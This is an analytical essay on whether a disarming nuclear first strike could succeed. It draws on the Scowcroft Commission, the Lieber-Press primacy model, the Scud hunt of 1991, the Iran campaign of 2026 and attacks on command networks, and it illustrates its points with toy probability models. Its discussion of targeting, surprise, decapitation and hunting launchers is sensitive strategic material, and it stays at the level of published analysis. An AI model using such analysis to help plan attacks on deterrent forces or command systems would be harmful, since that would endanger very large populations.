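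Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs* pointed out in 1983 that the protection would last only while Soviet submarine missiles could not threaten silos and bomber bases together. Like Bunn and Tsipis, the Commission expected better accuracy to remove that limit, which it thought would happen in the 1990s. American bombers also no longer carry nuclear weapons in normal times, so an attacker has less reason to strike their bases 15 minutes before the silos, and the silos lose the warning those explosions would have given.

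### Several legs as insurance

The Commission also argued that if the United States relied on only one or two legs, the Soviet Union could concentrate its research on defeating them and would gain far more from a success. With three, each leg insures against a breakthrough on another. Confidence in the silos had once made up for doubts about the bombers, and by 1983 the submarines and bombers were making up for doubts about the silos. The Commission expected submarines to stay hard to find for a long time, but still thought it unwise to depend on them as the only ballistic missile force.

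Suppose a research budget would give an attacker a 0.3 chance of a breakthrough against one leg if the attacker spent it all there, or a 0.1 chance against each of three legs if the attacker divided it. A country with only one leg would have a 0.3 chance of losing its deterrent. Having three legs would cut that chance 300-fold, to 0.001, if the breakthroughs were independent. If one discovery would make all three vulnerable, having three legs would cut the chance only threefold, to 0.1.

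Critics at the time thought the Commission had weakened its own argument. *The Politics of Saving the MX*, a 1983 article, pointed out that a long-lasting submarine force needed little insurance, and that the existing silo missiles could provide it without the new MX. This is a good objection to buying the MX, but it doesn't refute the case for having several legs, since people reasonably insure against unlikely events.

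The Commission's own two arguments are in more tension with each other. The Congressional Budget Office attributed the insurance to legs that can each survive a first strike. A silo force that survives only because the attack on the bombers gives it time does not insure against losing the bombers. The Commission rightly accepted that such a leg still contributes to deterrence, but it stops contributing if the other leg is lost.

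The Commission also worried about concentration within a leg, with the prospect of a few large submarines carrying about 200 warheads each. It recommended research on smaller boats that would present "radically different problems" to an attacker. The same reasoning applies within the submarine force, since a method of finding one type of boat might not work against the other.

### The 2006 model

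An attacker whose submarine missiles can destroy silos no longer has to choose which leg to warn. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, based their hypothetical American attack on Russia on this capability. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones to the forces that could react most quickly. They also aimed at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, so that the attack on each could begin without waiting for the slower land-based missiles.

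According to Pimpale's summary of the longer version of the work, the attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 aimpoints, including silos, garrisons, airfields and other military sites. Submarine missiles hit the garrisons and airfields. Submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombs hit the silos, and land-based missiles followed a few minutes later.

In the model, a surprise American strike had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and long-range land-based missile. According to Lieber and Press, this result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than they assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if the silos were 50 percent harder. These variations are larger than those Bunn and Tsipis tried in 1983, but Lieber and Press list them as alternatives, and the attack in the 1983 calculation was least effective when all the unfavorable variations were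 combined.

The result depended both on accurate weapons and on the assumption that Russia's forces were at their ordinary peacetime readiness, which was very low in 2006. Russian missile submarines had made about two patrols a year since 2000, compared with 60 in 1990, and most of the time all nine boats were in port. The bombers were at two bases, with their warheads stored elsewhere. The mobile launchers rarely left their garrisons, and they could fire from inside only if the crews received warning in time.

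In that condition, forces that usually depend on movement and concealment become fixed targets. An attacker can destroy submarines at their piers and launchers in their sheds without using sonar or searching for them. *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters about the model, quotes Lieber and Press's acknowledgment that a strike on an alerted Russian force would still probably fail, while a surprise attack at peacetime alert levels would have a reasonable chance of success.

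### Podvig's objections

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought Lieber and Press had exaggerated Russia's weakness. In *Open to question* (2006), he pointed out that only one of 15 flight tests of the new Topol-M missile had failed, that old missiles still flew successfully after 25 years in their silos, and that Russian bombers had taken part in four major exercises in 2005. These facts suggest that weapons which survived an attack would work, but they do little to show that the weapons would survive, since a well-maintained submarine in port is as easy to hit as a neglected one.

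Podvig's point about mobile launchers is more directly relevant to the model. Outsiders knew very little about how often the launchers went on patrol, and he thought it quite plausible that the rate was low but "a stretch to assume that they are zero". Lieber and Press replied that they had never claimed the launchers always stayed in garrison, but that experts had told them all of the launchers were sometimes inside at once. An attacker might wait for such a time, but would need to recognise it and have everything else ready on the same day.

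The longest dispute was about warning. Lieber and Press argued that Russia's radars had a large gap facing the Pacific, so its leaders might learn of an attack only when the warheads exploded. Podvig called this "simply impossible", because missiles from the Pacific could not reach all the targets. In *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), he added that when he tried to reproduce their missile trajectories, he found that Russian radars detected nearly all of them. Lieber and Press had put one radar in the wrong place on their map and drawn its field of view too narrow. Even if the gap was real, another radar would detect a missile flying from the Pacific to the Dombarovskiy missile base about 12 minutes before impact. Russia would get about as much warning of a launch off Norway, so the gap created no new danger.

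Lieber and Press answered that planners could use the Pacific submarines against eastern Russia, and stealth bombers and cruise missiles against western Russia. They also doubted that a few minutes' warning would be enough. By Pimpale's account, they expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the situation and respond, which is longer than Podvig's 12 minutes. Podvig may well have been right about the radars, but correcting the map would not by itself have saved the silos. Launchers already in the field would have mattered more, because they survive even if no one in Moscow decides in time.

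### What an alert changes

Alert status is a common cause of success or failure against all three legs. An alarmed government can act on the same intelligence to send submarines to sea, disperse launchers and scatter bombers at the same time, which lowers the attacker's chances against every leg. The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern of the 2006 argument.

| Leg | In peacetime | Chance of success | On alert | Chance of success |
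|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Nearly all in port | 0.6 | At sea | 0.05 |
| Mobile launchers | In garrison | 0.8 | Dispersed and hidden | 0.1 |
| Bombers | Parked at a few bases | 0.95 | Scattered, with crews ready | 0.3 |
| All three | | 0.46 | | 0.0015 |

No single leg becomes more than 12 times harder to defeat, but the chance of defeating all three falls by a factor of about 300. The silos stay in place, though an alarmed leadership may be quicker to fire their missiles.

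If the attacker thinks the victim is equally likely to be on alert or not, its average chances of success against the three legs are about 0.33, 0.45 and 0.63. Its chance of success against all three is 0.23, found by multiplying the chances within each alert state and then averaging the two products. Multiplying the averages instead gives 0.09, which is too low. The attacker need not rely on an average, because it can look at the piers and garrisons before deciding, but the victim can change its alert status after the attacker has looked.

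James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School argued, in an exchange of letters that Lantis and colleagues published, that the model's assumptions about readiness decided its outcome. The model assumed that the United States had fully prepared its forces without anyone noticing, while Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers on a few runways and its launchers in garrison. Wirtz also thought that a strike would not work in a crisis, when an American president might have a reason to attack, because Russia would have raised its alert. Russia is exposed in calm times, when no American president has a reason to attack.

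Leaders do not choose the day of a strike at random, so the relevant probability is the chance of success on days when a president would seriously consider one. If Russia is at peacetime readiness on 95 days in 100, then with the invented figures above, a strike on a random day would succeed about 43 percent of the time. If Russia were on alert on four in five of the days when a president seriously considered a strike, the chance of success on those days would average about 9 percent.

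Lieber and Press accepted that a strike without a preceding crisis was very unlikely and that Russia could protect itself for the time being by sending out a few submarines and launchers. They replied in Lantis and colleagues that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia was especially unlikely to do so after the German invasion of 1941. They also expected dispersal to become less reliable, because submarine crews that rarely went to sea were losing the skills to evade pursuit and American tracking was improving. Elsewhere they warned that dispersal in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack and tempt the other side to strike first.

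Wirtz probably makes his strongest point when he reverses the scenario. If Russia had the same advantages against an unprepared United States, he wrote, only American submarines at sea would survive. Surprise would make the silos, bombers and submarines in port vulnerable together, as it did for Russia, but would not expose submarines already on patrol. Surprise could threaten every Russian leg in 2006 because Russia so seldom sent its submarines out.

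Lieber and Press thought an American strike on China, unlike one on Russia, could succeed either as a surprise or in the middle of a Chinese alert. China then had 18 long-range missiles, all at fixed sites, with their warheads in storage. Fuelling one took about two hours. An alert would have made little difference because the missiles could not move or launch quickly.

### Readiness in 2026

Russia and China have both become better at detecting an attack. Pimpale reports that Russia has six of a planned ten Tundra warning satellites and that its Voronezh radars recently achieved full coverage, which the Soviet Union never had. The radar gap that Podvig disputed should therefore no longer matter. China has also built warning satellites and large radars. However, Pimpale thinks that Russia would still have too little time to launch before the first warheads arrived, because missiles fired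 from nearby waters have a short flight.

Russia, China and the United States all allow themselves to launch on warning. A Russian policy of 2024 permits nuclear use on reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing the border. A Chinese military document describes launching after China has confirmed an enemy launch but before the warheads land, though the warheads China keeps in storage could not be used that quickly. American doctrine permits launch on warning but does not commit the country to it. A Clinton administration official said in 1997 that the policy was to wait for detonations before retaliating, and Pimpale thinks it highly likely that this is still the practice. Pimpale suspects that Russia and China would also wait for at least one explosion.

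Given that preference, part of the Scowcroft argument applies again. If a government will not fire until a warhead explodes, the first explosion anywhere allows it to start launching from every silo still intact. An attacker therefore needs its warheads to arrive within minutes of one another across a whole country.

The three countries differ more in how much of their forces they keep dispersed. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, and the United States has no mobile launchers. The United States normally has eight or nine of its 14 missile submarines at sea. Most nuclear states keep only a fraction of theirs on patrol, and Pimpale expects an attacker to face at most a handful outside port. Surprise would gain an attacker much less against the United States than against Russia or China, because most of the American submarine force would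 already be out of reach.

### Two hard tasks, or more

Pimpale concludes from these peacetime habits that an attacker's problem reduces to two hard tasks: finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before it can launch.

Grouping "everything else" in this way makes sense because in peacetime an attacker can use the same method against every leg, provided enough accurate warheads arrive at the right time. The American target list that Montoya and Kemp sketched covers Russia's mobile launchers, bombers and submarines in port with 12 bases. After a full dispersal, the attacker could face 198 launchers, 13 submarines and about 50 bombers as separate targets, most of them at unknown positions. The silos add more than a hundred targets in either case, but the attacker already knows where they are.

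Speed also favours the attacker in this task. Pimpale estimates that a submarine close to the coast could hit coastal targets in under five minutes and targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about ten. To launch on warning, the victim has to complete six steps in order:

1. detect the attack
2. pass the information to leaders
3. decide who is attacking and with what
4. send out the launch order
5. carry out the launch
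6. get the missiles a safe distance away

The defender now has to complete every step in time, so multiplying the probabilities lowers its chance of success. If each of six steps has a 0.9 chance of finishing in time, given that the earlier steps did, the whole sequence has only a 0.53 chance. Attacks on communications could lower it further.

But the attack depends on surprise, and preparing for it could alert Russia. The 2006 plan needed more submarines in position than the United States normally has at sea. According to Pimpale, Lieber and Press proposed to hide the buildup by keeping some boats on patrol past their return dates while others left on schedule, so that Russia would see only a few late arrivals. Suppose that the extra submarines raise the chance of success, given surprise, from 0.5 to 0.7, but reduce the chance of achieving surprise from 0.9 to 0.6. If an attack without surprise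 always fails, the overall chance of success falls from 0.45 to 0.42, making the larger force slightly worse than the smaller one.

The search for submarines creates a similar problem. It is easier in peacetime because fewer boats are at sea, but the attacker must still find all of them and stay close enough to sink them when the other warheads land. If one crew notices that it is being followed, Russia may send more boats to sea and move the launchers out of garrison, which would make both of Pimpale's tasks harder. Sinking a boat early would be an even clearer warning. Russia dispersed its bombers after the Ukrainian drone attack of 2025, and it might react similarly here.

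The attacker's chance of success against all the legs can't exceed its chance of finding every submarine, however exposed the other legs are. If it has a 0.6 chance of hitting all the fixed targets in time and a 0.2 chance of finding every submarine, its chance of doing both is 0.12 if the two are independent and at most 0.2 if they are correlated.

Pimpale's count also depends on all the launchers being in garrison. Russia could keep one in twenty in the field, or about ten at present numbers. Podvig estimated in 2006 that normal operations called for no more than a quarter of them to be out, which would now mean up to 50. In either case, the attacker would have a third hard task, tracking moving launchers, even before Russia raised its alert.

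## Hunting submarines and mobile missiles: the Cold War, Iraq and Iran

An attacker has to search for submarines once they are at sea and for mobile missile launchers once they leave their garrisons. The sea and the countryside are very different places to search, but the same spies, satellites and analysts may support both searches. If skill at one carries over to the other, a state that learns to follow submarines should soon be able to follow missile trucks. The United States followed Soviet missile submarines for much of the Cold War, and it hunted mobile launchers in Iraq in 1991 and, with Israel, in Iran in 2026.

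### Following Soviet submarines

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that hidden nuclear forces have been much easier to find than most strategists believe. They say the United States built substantial intelligence capabilities against both submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War.

The better-known success was at sea. In the early 1950s the US Navy developed the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of listening arrays on the seabed. The Naval Submarine League explains that the arrays alerted American forces to a passing submarine so they could get into place to follow it. The arrays did not have to fix the submarine's exact position to do this. Navy stations on land also took bearings on the submarines' radio transmissions.

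An operation in 1978 shows how satellites, spies, seabed sensors and attack submarines were used together. According to the Submarine Force Museum, American satellites and a Norwegian intelligence effort sponsored by the CIA indicated that a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine would probably soon leave the Kola Peninsula. Operators of the seabed array off Norway were alerted and listened as the boat rounded the North Cape. The attack submarine USS Batfish, which had come from Norfolk, Virginia, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted it in the Norwegian Sea on 17 March.

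Geography made it much easier for the United States to hunt Soviet submarines. In the early 1970s their missiles had a range of only about 1,300 miles, so they had to sail far from home to threaten American cities. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow chokepoints, most famously the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines could sail straight into the open ocean.

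The Navy also had to learn to recognize Soviet submarines. The first SOSUS station opened in 1954, but Rule (2012), in *Faulty Intelligence Nearly "Sank" SOSUS During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, recalls that for the next eight years its operators had no idea what a Soviet submarine would look like on their displays. Knowing this would not have helped them find truck-mounted missiles.

Long and Green think the Soviet Union was slow to respond, both in how it used its submarines and in their technology. In 1970 and 1971 it began testing a submarine missile with a range of 4,200 miles, which eventually let its submarines threaten the United States from protected "bastions" near home, without passing through the chokepoints. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association describes this as a tremendous shock to the Navy, which had become adept at tracking the older boats. By the 1980s the Navy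 was planning to hunt the submarines inside the bastions. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan’s Maritime Strategy*, note that the strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

This history is hard to turn into a probability. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects sceptics to object to how often they rely on words such as "likely" and "could have". The Navy has released heavily censored reports of two trailing operations, but following one submarine well does not show how often the Navy could follow all of them on the same day. If it had a 0.8 chance of tracking each of ten boats at a given moment, and those chances were independent, it would track all ten only about 11 percent of the time. The chances were probably not independent, because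 noisy boats of the same design were passing through the same chokepoints. That would have raised the chance of tracking all ten, but it also meant that one new missile could free many boats from the chokepoints at once.

### Mobile missiles and the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment

When the Soviet Union began deploying intercontinental missiles on trucks in the mid-1980s, the United States had been using seabed equipment to listen for submarines for three decades. Very little of that equipment could help find the trucks. Ross reports that Long and Green trace how a separate effort against mobile missiles used satellites to intercept signals and, later, drones to map and track the launchers.

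*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American research project of the late 1980s. The project was meant to use expert systems, an early form of AI that applies if-then rules written by human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. B-2 bomber crews would then have carried out the plans. According to Geist and Lohn, this and other planned systems would together have severely challenged the survivability of the Soviet arsenal if the United States had completed them.

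Horowitz and colleagues add that the AI of the time struggled with such tasks. Expert systems do well in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones, and a crew trying to hide a missile will avoid being predictable. The project also addressed only part of the problem, because faster planning shortens the delay between a sighting and an order but doesn't help find the launcher. A bomber flying from the United States would still have taken hours to arrive, and the launcher could have moved in the meantime.

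### The Scud hunt of 1991

The United States had to hunt mobile missiles in wartime during the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, most of them at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Coalition aircraft bombed the fixed launch sites in the opening hours, but Iraq used only mobile launchers. It had probably moved many of them to hiding places by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the bombing began. American analysts had noticed vehicles disappearing from the bases a few at a time but did not find out where they went, and the air planners did not recognise a general dispersal.

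Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a figure of 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. This overstates the attack on the launchers, because many patrols found no Scuds and bombed something else. About 1,460 strikes were against missile targets of any kind, including factories, fixed sites, and the culverts and overpasses where launchers might be hiding. Crews reported attacking a mobile launcher in only about 215 of those strikes.

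These crews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces on the ground claimed another nine to eleven. Iraq probably had no more than thirty-odd at the start, and at least 19 survived. Time reported that commanders had publicly claimed only 16, that Iraq later said it had lost none, and that a Pentagon spokesman conceded the damage was less than previously thought. In Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, United Nations inspectors said they could find no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Many of the supposed launchers were fuel trucks or similar vehicles. The coalition may have destroyed a handful of launchers, but nobody has confirmed any.

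The main difficulty was seeing the launcher from the air. In a trial in late 1990, American crews flew at night against a real Scud launcher and could hardly find it even when they had its exact coordinates. During the war, patrolling crews saw 42 launches but found a target well enough to attack in only eight cases. A launcher could drive five miles in ten minutes, after which it might be anywhere in an area of 78 square miles. Iraqi crews also shortened their preparations, avoided using the radio before a launch and set out decoys. Inspectors on the ground could not tell some of the decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

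The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's missile fire, which fell from an average of 4.7 launches a day in the first week to 1.5 a day afterwards. But the crews partly recovered, and in the last eight days they fired about as many missiles as in the second week.

Iraq should have been easier to search than the Soviet Union. It was smaller, much of the launch area was desert, and its air force hardly contested the sky. The United States also had much of the satellite, interception and analytical capability it had built for the Cold War. If skill at finding submarines carried over readily to finding missile trucks, some sign of it should have appeared in 1991. American planners had barely prepared for this hunt and had only six weeks to learn. That may explain why none did, but needing to prepare separately for each kind of target is itself evidence that the skills are largely separate.

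### Iran's launchers

Israel and Iran fought in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a longer campaign, which lasted nearly 40 days and had Iran's missile force among its central targets. This time the attackers claimed far better results. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports an Israeli statement that 70 percent of Iran's launchers were out of action by day 16. Later in March an Israeli official said more than 335 had been destroyed, according to *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The official described this as 70 percent of launch capacity, which would imply a prewar force of about 480 launchers.

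In early April, US assessments held that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, while the Israeli military thought that only 20 to 25 percent were still operational. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) attributes the difference to how the two countries counted buried launchers. Iran kept many launchers in tunnels and underground "missile cities", and bombing had sealed some of them inside. Israel subtracted the trapped launchers from Iran's force, but the United States did not. On these figures, at least a quarter of Iran's launchers were buried but intact.

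Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) describes leaked US intelligence from early May indicating that Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, launchers and underground facilities. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* reports that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers. That would mean it had lost only about 30 percent, compared with the 70 percent Israel claimed in March.

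FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) disputes the gloomier accounts. The think tank, which argues for further strikes on Iran, estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers, but concedes that it does not know how many the strikes destroyed and how many they damaged or cut off. The commander of American forces in the region told the Senate that the leaked figures were wrong, but gave no others. In November, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) described a low-confidence American estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left.

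The Pentagon preferred to cite the number of missiles Iran was firing, as it had with Iraq. KQ2 quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth saying on 19 March that ballistic missile attacks on American forces were down 90 percent. A fall that large shows the campaign was working, but not how many launchers Iran had lost, because launches may also have fallen for other reasons. CSIS mentions a breakdown in Iranian command, and FDD thinks Iran was saving its missiles and using drones instead. Iran still launched 15 ballistic missiles on 26 March, almost four weeks into the war.

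These estimates suggest that the attackers did much better than in 1991, even if Iran kept 70 percent of its launchers. Control of the air was probably necessary, since the United States and Israel could hardly have struck more than 15,000 targets in the first two weeks if Iran had been able to keep their aircraft away. But it can't be the whole reason, because the coalition also flew over Iraq with little opposition.

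AI-assisted targeting may have helped find launchers. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite and intercepted data on mobile launchers than human analysts can process, and software that sorts it could pick out likely hiding places sooner. But the published damage estimates do not distinguish launchers that software found from those that people found, so they do not show how much AI helped.

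How Iran based its missiles may explain as much as either. Iraq scattered a few dozen launchers across the desert, while Iran kept many of its launchers in large underground bases with fixed entrances. By April the United States and Israel were bombing those entrances and the bulldozers that could clear them. This part of the campaign was more like an attack on garrisons than a search for hidden trucks. Bombing the entrances also made the launchers' fates depend on one another, because one collapsed entrance could trap every launcher behind it and one bulldozer could free them all.

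### What the searches had in common

The hunts for submarines and mobile missiles used many of the same sources in their early stages, but had much less in common later. Satellites photographed both shipyards and missile bases. The Space Review calls them the main American source on new Soviet submarines before the boats went to sea, and they detected the largest type, the Typhoon, while it was under construction. Spies, radio interception and the analysts who combined the reports could also help with either search.

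| Part of the search | Submarines | Mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Showed boats getting ready for sea | Gave no reliable picture of where Iraq's launchers had gone |
| Radio interception | Gave bearings on boats that transmitted | Yielded little in Iraq, where orders went by landline or courier |
| People on the spot | Norwegian sources reported likely departures | Special forces searched the Iraqi desert |
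| Close tracking | Seabed arrays and towed sonar | Radar and infrared sensors on aircraft |
| Geography | Narrow exits to the Atlantic | Roads, bridges, culverts and tunnels |
| Access | Mostly international waters | The enemy's airspace |

The shared intelligence sources mostly revealed that a submarine or missile launcher had left its base, or was about to. Finding it after that required equipment and knowledge suited only to that kind of target. The shared sources could also be much more useful in one hunt than in another. Intercepting radio signals helped reveal Soviet submarines, but it was far less useful against Iraqi missile units, which kept radio silence.

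A small model shows how much a shared first stage can do. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that intelligence reveals a dispersal in time, and that it does so for both forces or for neither. The search that follows then has a 0.5 chance of finding every submarine but only a 0.02 chance of finding every launcher. The overall chances are 0.3 for the submarines and 0.012 for the launchers, and multiplying them gives 0.0036. The true joint chance is

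0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.006

This joint chance is two-thirds higher than the product of the separate chances, so the shared intelligence creates positive dependence. But it is still below 0.01, and even perfect intelligence would raise it only to 0.01. Increasing the chance of finding the launchers from 0.02 to 0.5 would raise the joint chance to 0.15.

A common cause therefore makes much difference only if it affects the later stages. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that this now happens, because sensors are everywhere and data analysis can find both moving missiles and submarines. Horowitz and colleagues agree that machine learning could in principle help to locate both, but they caution that a disarming strike needs the answers in real time. The historical record offers little support for the stronger claim, because the United States' abilities to track submarines and to hunt mobile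 missiles did not peak at the same time. It was good at following submarines in the decades when it had hardly begun to work on hunting mobile missiles. It seems to have become better at attacking launchers since 1991, but submarines are now much quieter than when it tracked them most easily.

The hunts for submarines and mobile missiles can also compete for resources. In February 1991, American commanders found that F-15E fighters were very effective at destroying tanks with laser-guided bombs, but could assign only about half of the F-15E sorties to that task because the Scud hunt used most of the rest. Submarine and missile hunters would seldom need the same aircraft, but they would need the same satellites and analysts at the same time.

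### From weeks to minutes

Some differences between a disarming strike and these three hunts would favour the attacker, and others the defender. The attacker's worst problem is time. If Israel is right that the campaign disabled 70 percent of Iran's launchers in 16 days, and the rate was steady, it disabled about 7 percent of the remaining launchers each day. A nuclear attacker has minutes or hours, and needs to leave far fewer launchers intact. If a quarter of Russia's 198 mobile launchers survived, as the more optimistic Israeli figure for Iran would suggest, Russia would have about 50 missiles left. If half survived, it would have about 100.

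Nuclear weapons would make it easier to destroy a mobile launcher whose position was known only approximately. In 1991, telling a pilot that a Scud had just taken off from somewhere within a particular square mile was usually not enough, because the pilot had to see the launcher to bomb it. A nuclear warhead could destroy an unprotected launch truck anywhere in that area. But the coalition often learned even a launcher's approximate position only when the missile took off, which in a nuclear war would be too late.

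Iraq had months to disperse before the bombing began, so the Scud hunt probably makes a surprise disarming strike look harder than it would be. The Cold War trailing operations may make such a strike look easier than it would be, because they took place in peacetime. American crews that lost a submarine could look for it again, and they did not have to sink all the submarines at the same moment.

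Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so they could lose launchers without losing their protection against a nuclear attack. Geist and Lohn note that the United States wants to be able to track the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power, and that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten their own more sophisticated forces. The results in Iran give Russia and China some reason for concern, but show only what the technology can do against Iranian basing.

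No state had to destroy submarines and mobile launchers at once in any of the three episodes, so they are not a direct test of whether success against one goes with success against the other. Three cases would also be too few to establish a reliable correlation. They are firmer evidence of how badly an attacker can misjudge its own success. In 1991, crews reported destroying more than twice as many mobile launchers as Iraq probably owned. A commander who believed them would have concluded that Iraq had no mobile launchers left, when it still had at least 19.

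## An attack on the command network

Finding submarines takes different sensors from finding mobile launchers, but the crews of both would wait for an order from the same government. If the order never came, their weapons would be useless. In *The Three-Body Problem*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), Edelman (2026) examines decapitation, an attack on a country's leaders and command network. Edelman thinks such an attack is unlikely, but that it is probably the only way to win a nuclear war decisively.

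### One network behind every leg

To retaliate, a government has to learn of the attack, decide on a reply and get the order to crews who can carry it out. Every leg needs the decision and the order, but early warning matters most to silos and bombers, which may have only minutes, and least to submarines already at sea. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American network, including satellites, radars, command posts, landlines and radios. One operations centre in Nebraska can send launch messages to silos, bombers and submarines. According to Edelman, Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, and permission to launch is valid only with codes from at least two of them. Cutting off any two would therefore block the normal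 route to every leg.

The command network also has fewer parts to hit than the delivery systems. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites. An attack on its delivery systems would have to strike about 500 targets: roughly 450 silos, a few dozen launch control centres, at least three airfields, two submarine bases and several warhead stores. If each target independently has a 0.99 chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying every target is 0.74 for 30 targets and below 0.01 for 500.

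This comparison makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. Some command posts are on aircraft or vehicles, and Press accepts that the command posts of the most sophisticated nuclear powers can be very secure. The attacker also has to cut every path between surviving leaders and surviving weapons, because a single working path can carry a launch order. Poorer nuclear states have fewer paths and less money to protect them.

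Lieber and Press left the command network out of their models of a disarming strike, as analysts usually do. Press calls the omission conservative, because real war plans probably concentrate on the network, but concedes that it drew attention away from the network, which may be the weaker target. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, makes a similar complaint about the wider literature, much of which treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain.

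The American command network has sometimes been slow even when not under attack. Edelman describes Ivory Item, a series of exercises held under President Carter in the 1970s. In one, the defense secretary could not gather all the senior commanders on a secure call, and several commanders could not reach their secure phones in time. Carter was shocked to learn that no earlier president had taken part in such an exercise. Edelman thinks the neglect continued after the 1970s. The main system for sending launch messages used 1970s-era floppy disks until about 2019.

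Edelman also worries about attacks on satellites. Russia and China have both tested missiles that can destroy satellites, and Russia appears to be developing an orbital nuclear weapon that could disable American warning satellites. Russia depends less on satellites, so it would lose less. Edelman acknowledges that James Acton, in a 2025 article on the survivability of command systems, is much less worried and thinks the problem is manageable.

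### What delay does to each leg

An attack on the network does not have to succeed completely to help a disarming strike. Press, like Winter-Levy, thinks it could help just by buying time, whether by reducing warning, slowing the decision or hindering communication. In the chain rule, delay raises the conditional chance of success against each leg. The figures below are invented.

| Leg | Chance of success if orders go out in time | If orders are an hour late |
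|---|---|---|
| Silos | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mobile launchers | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bombers | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Submarines at sea | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.002 | 0.057 |

The delay at most triples the chance of defeating any single leg, but it raises the chance of defeating all four 25-fold. If the attacker has a 50% chance of causing the delay, its overall chance of defeating all four legs is 0.029. An analyst who averaged each row and multiplied the averages would get 0.016.

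An hour's delay helps the attacker far more against some legs than others. Missiles in silos and bombers on the runway would still be there when the remaining warheads arrived, and mobile launchers might not have left their garrisons. But an attacker that has not found a submarine in months of searching is unlikely to find it in one more hour, and the crew can fire when the order arrives. Britain's missile submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire, so an hour would hardly matter to it. Submarines therefore remain the attacker's hardest target, and in the table they keep the joint chance of success below 0.1.

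Lasting paralysis would be different because it could neutralise submarines without anyone finding them. It is an alternative to destroying the weapons, so its probability adds to the attacker's chances:

P(no retaliation) = P(paralysis) + P(no paralysis) × P(every leg destroyed)

If a first strike has a 0.05 chance of paralyzing the command network and, failing that, a 0.029 chance of destroying every leg, its total chance of success is 0.078. Most of that chance comes from paralysis, even though paralysis is unlikely.

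However, the first term is easy to overestimate, because the attacker has to keep the surviving weapons cut off from command for as long as they work. If a surviving official reaches a working transmitter after a week, the attacker has only postponed retaliation. The attacker could use that week to hunt submarines, but its success would then depend on finding them.

Attacking the network can also make the legs harder to destroy. Press warns that a country whose communications are failing may take the failure as the start of a disarming strike, and respond by dispersing its forces and letting more people launch them. A conventional war could trigger this response by accident, because almost every large American campaign since 1991 has opened with strikes on radars, communications and leaders, and several nuclear states use some of the same systems for conventional and nuclear forces. In the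 invented example of Russia's alert status, full dispersal cut the attacker's chance about 300-fold, much more than the 25-fold gain from delay here. An attacker would therefore want the network to fail only when the warheads arrive.

Press notes that dispersal protects a force against a disarming strike only if the power to launch also spreads beyond the top leaders. Otherwise an attacker could disarm the scattered launchers by killing a few people in the capital.

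### Launching without the centre

Britain has the simplest arrangement for a submarine crew that loses contact with its government. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine. The captain opens it only after a long and complex process to establish that an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending an order. British missiles have no electronic locks that require an outside code, and the crew has everything it needs for a launch on board.

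The letters free Britain's entire force from central orders, because submarines are its only leg. They do not guarantee retaliation, since Forces News lists four instructions that the prime minister is thought to choose between: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the boat under American or Australian command. Only the prime minister knows which one the letter contains, so an attacker has to guess. Suppose the attacker has a 0.5 chance of permanently stopping orders from London, and thinks the letter is equally likely to lead to retaliation or not. If it cannot find the submarine, it has at most a 0.25 chance of escaping retaliation.

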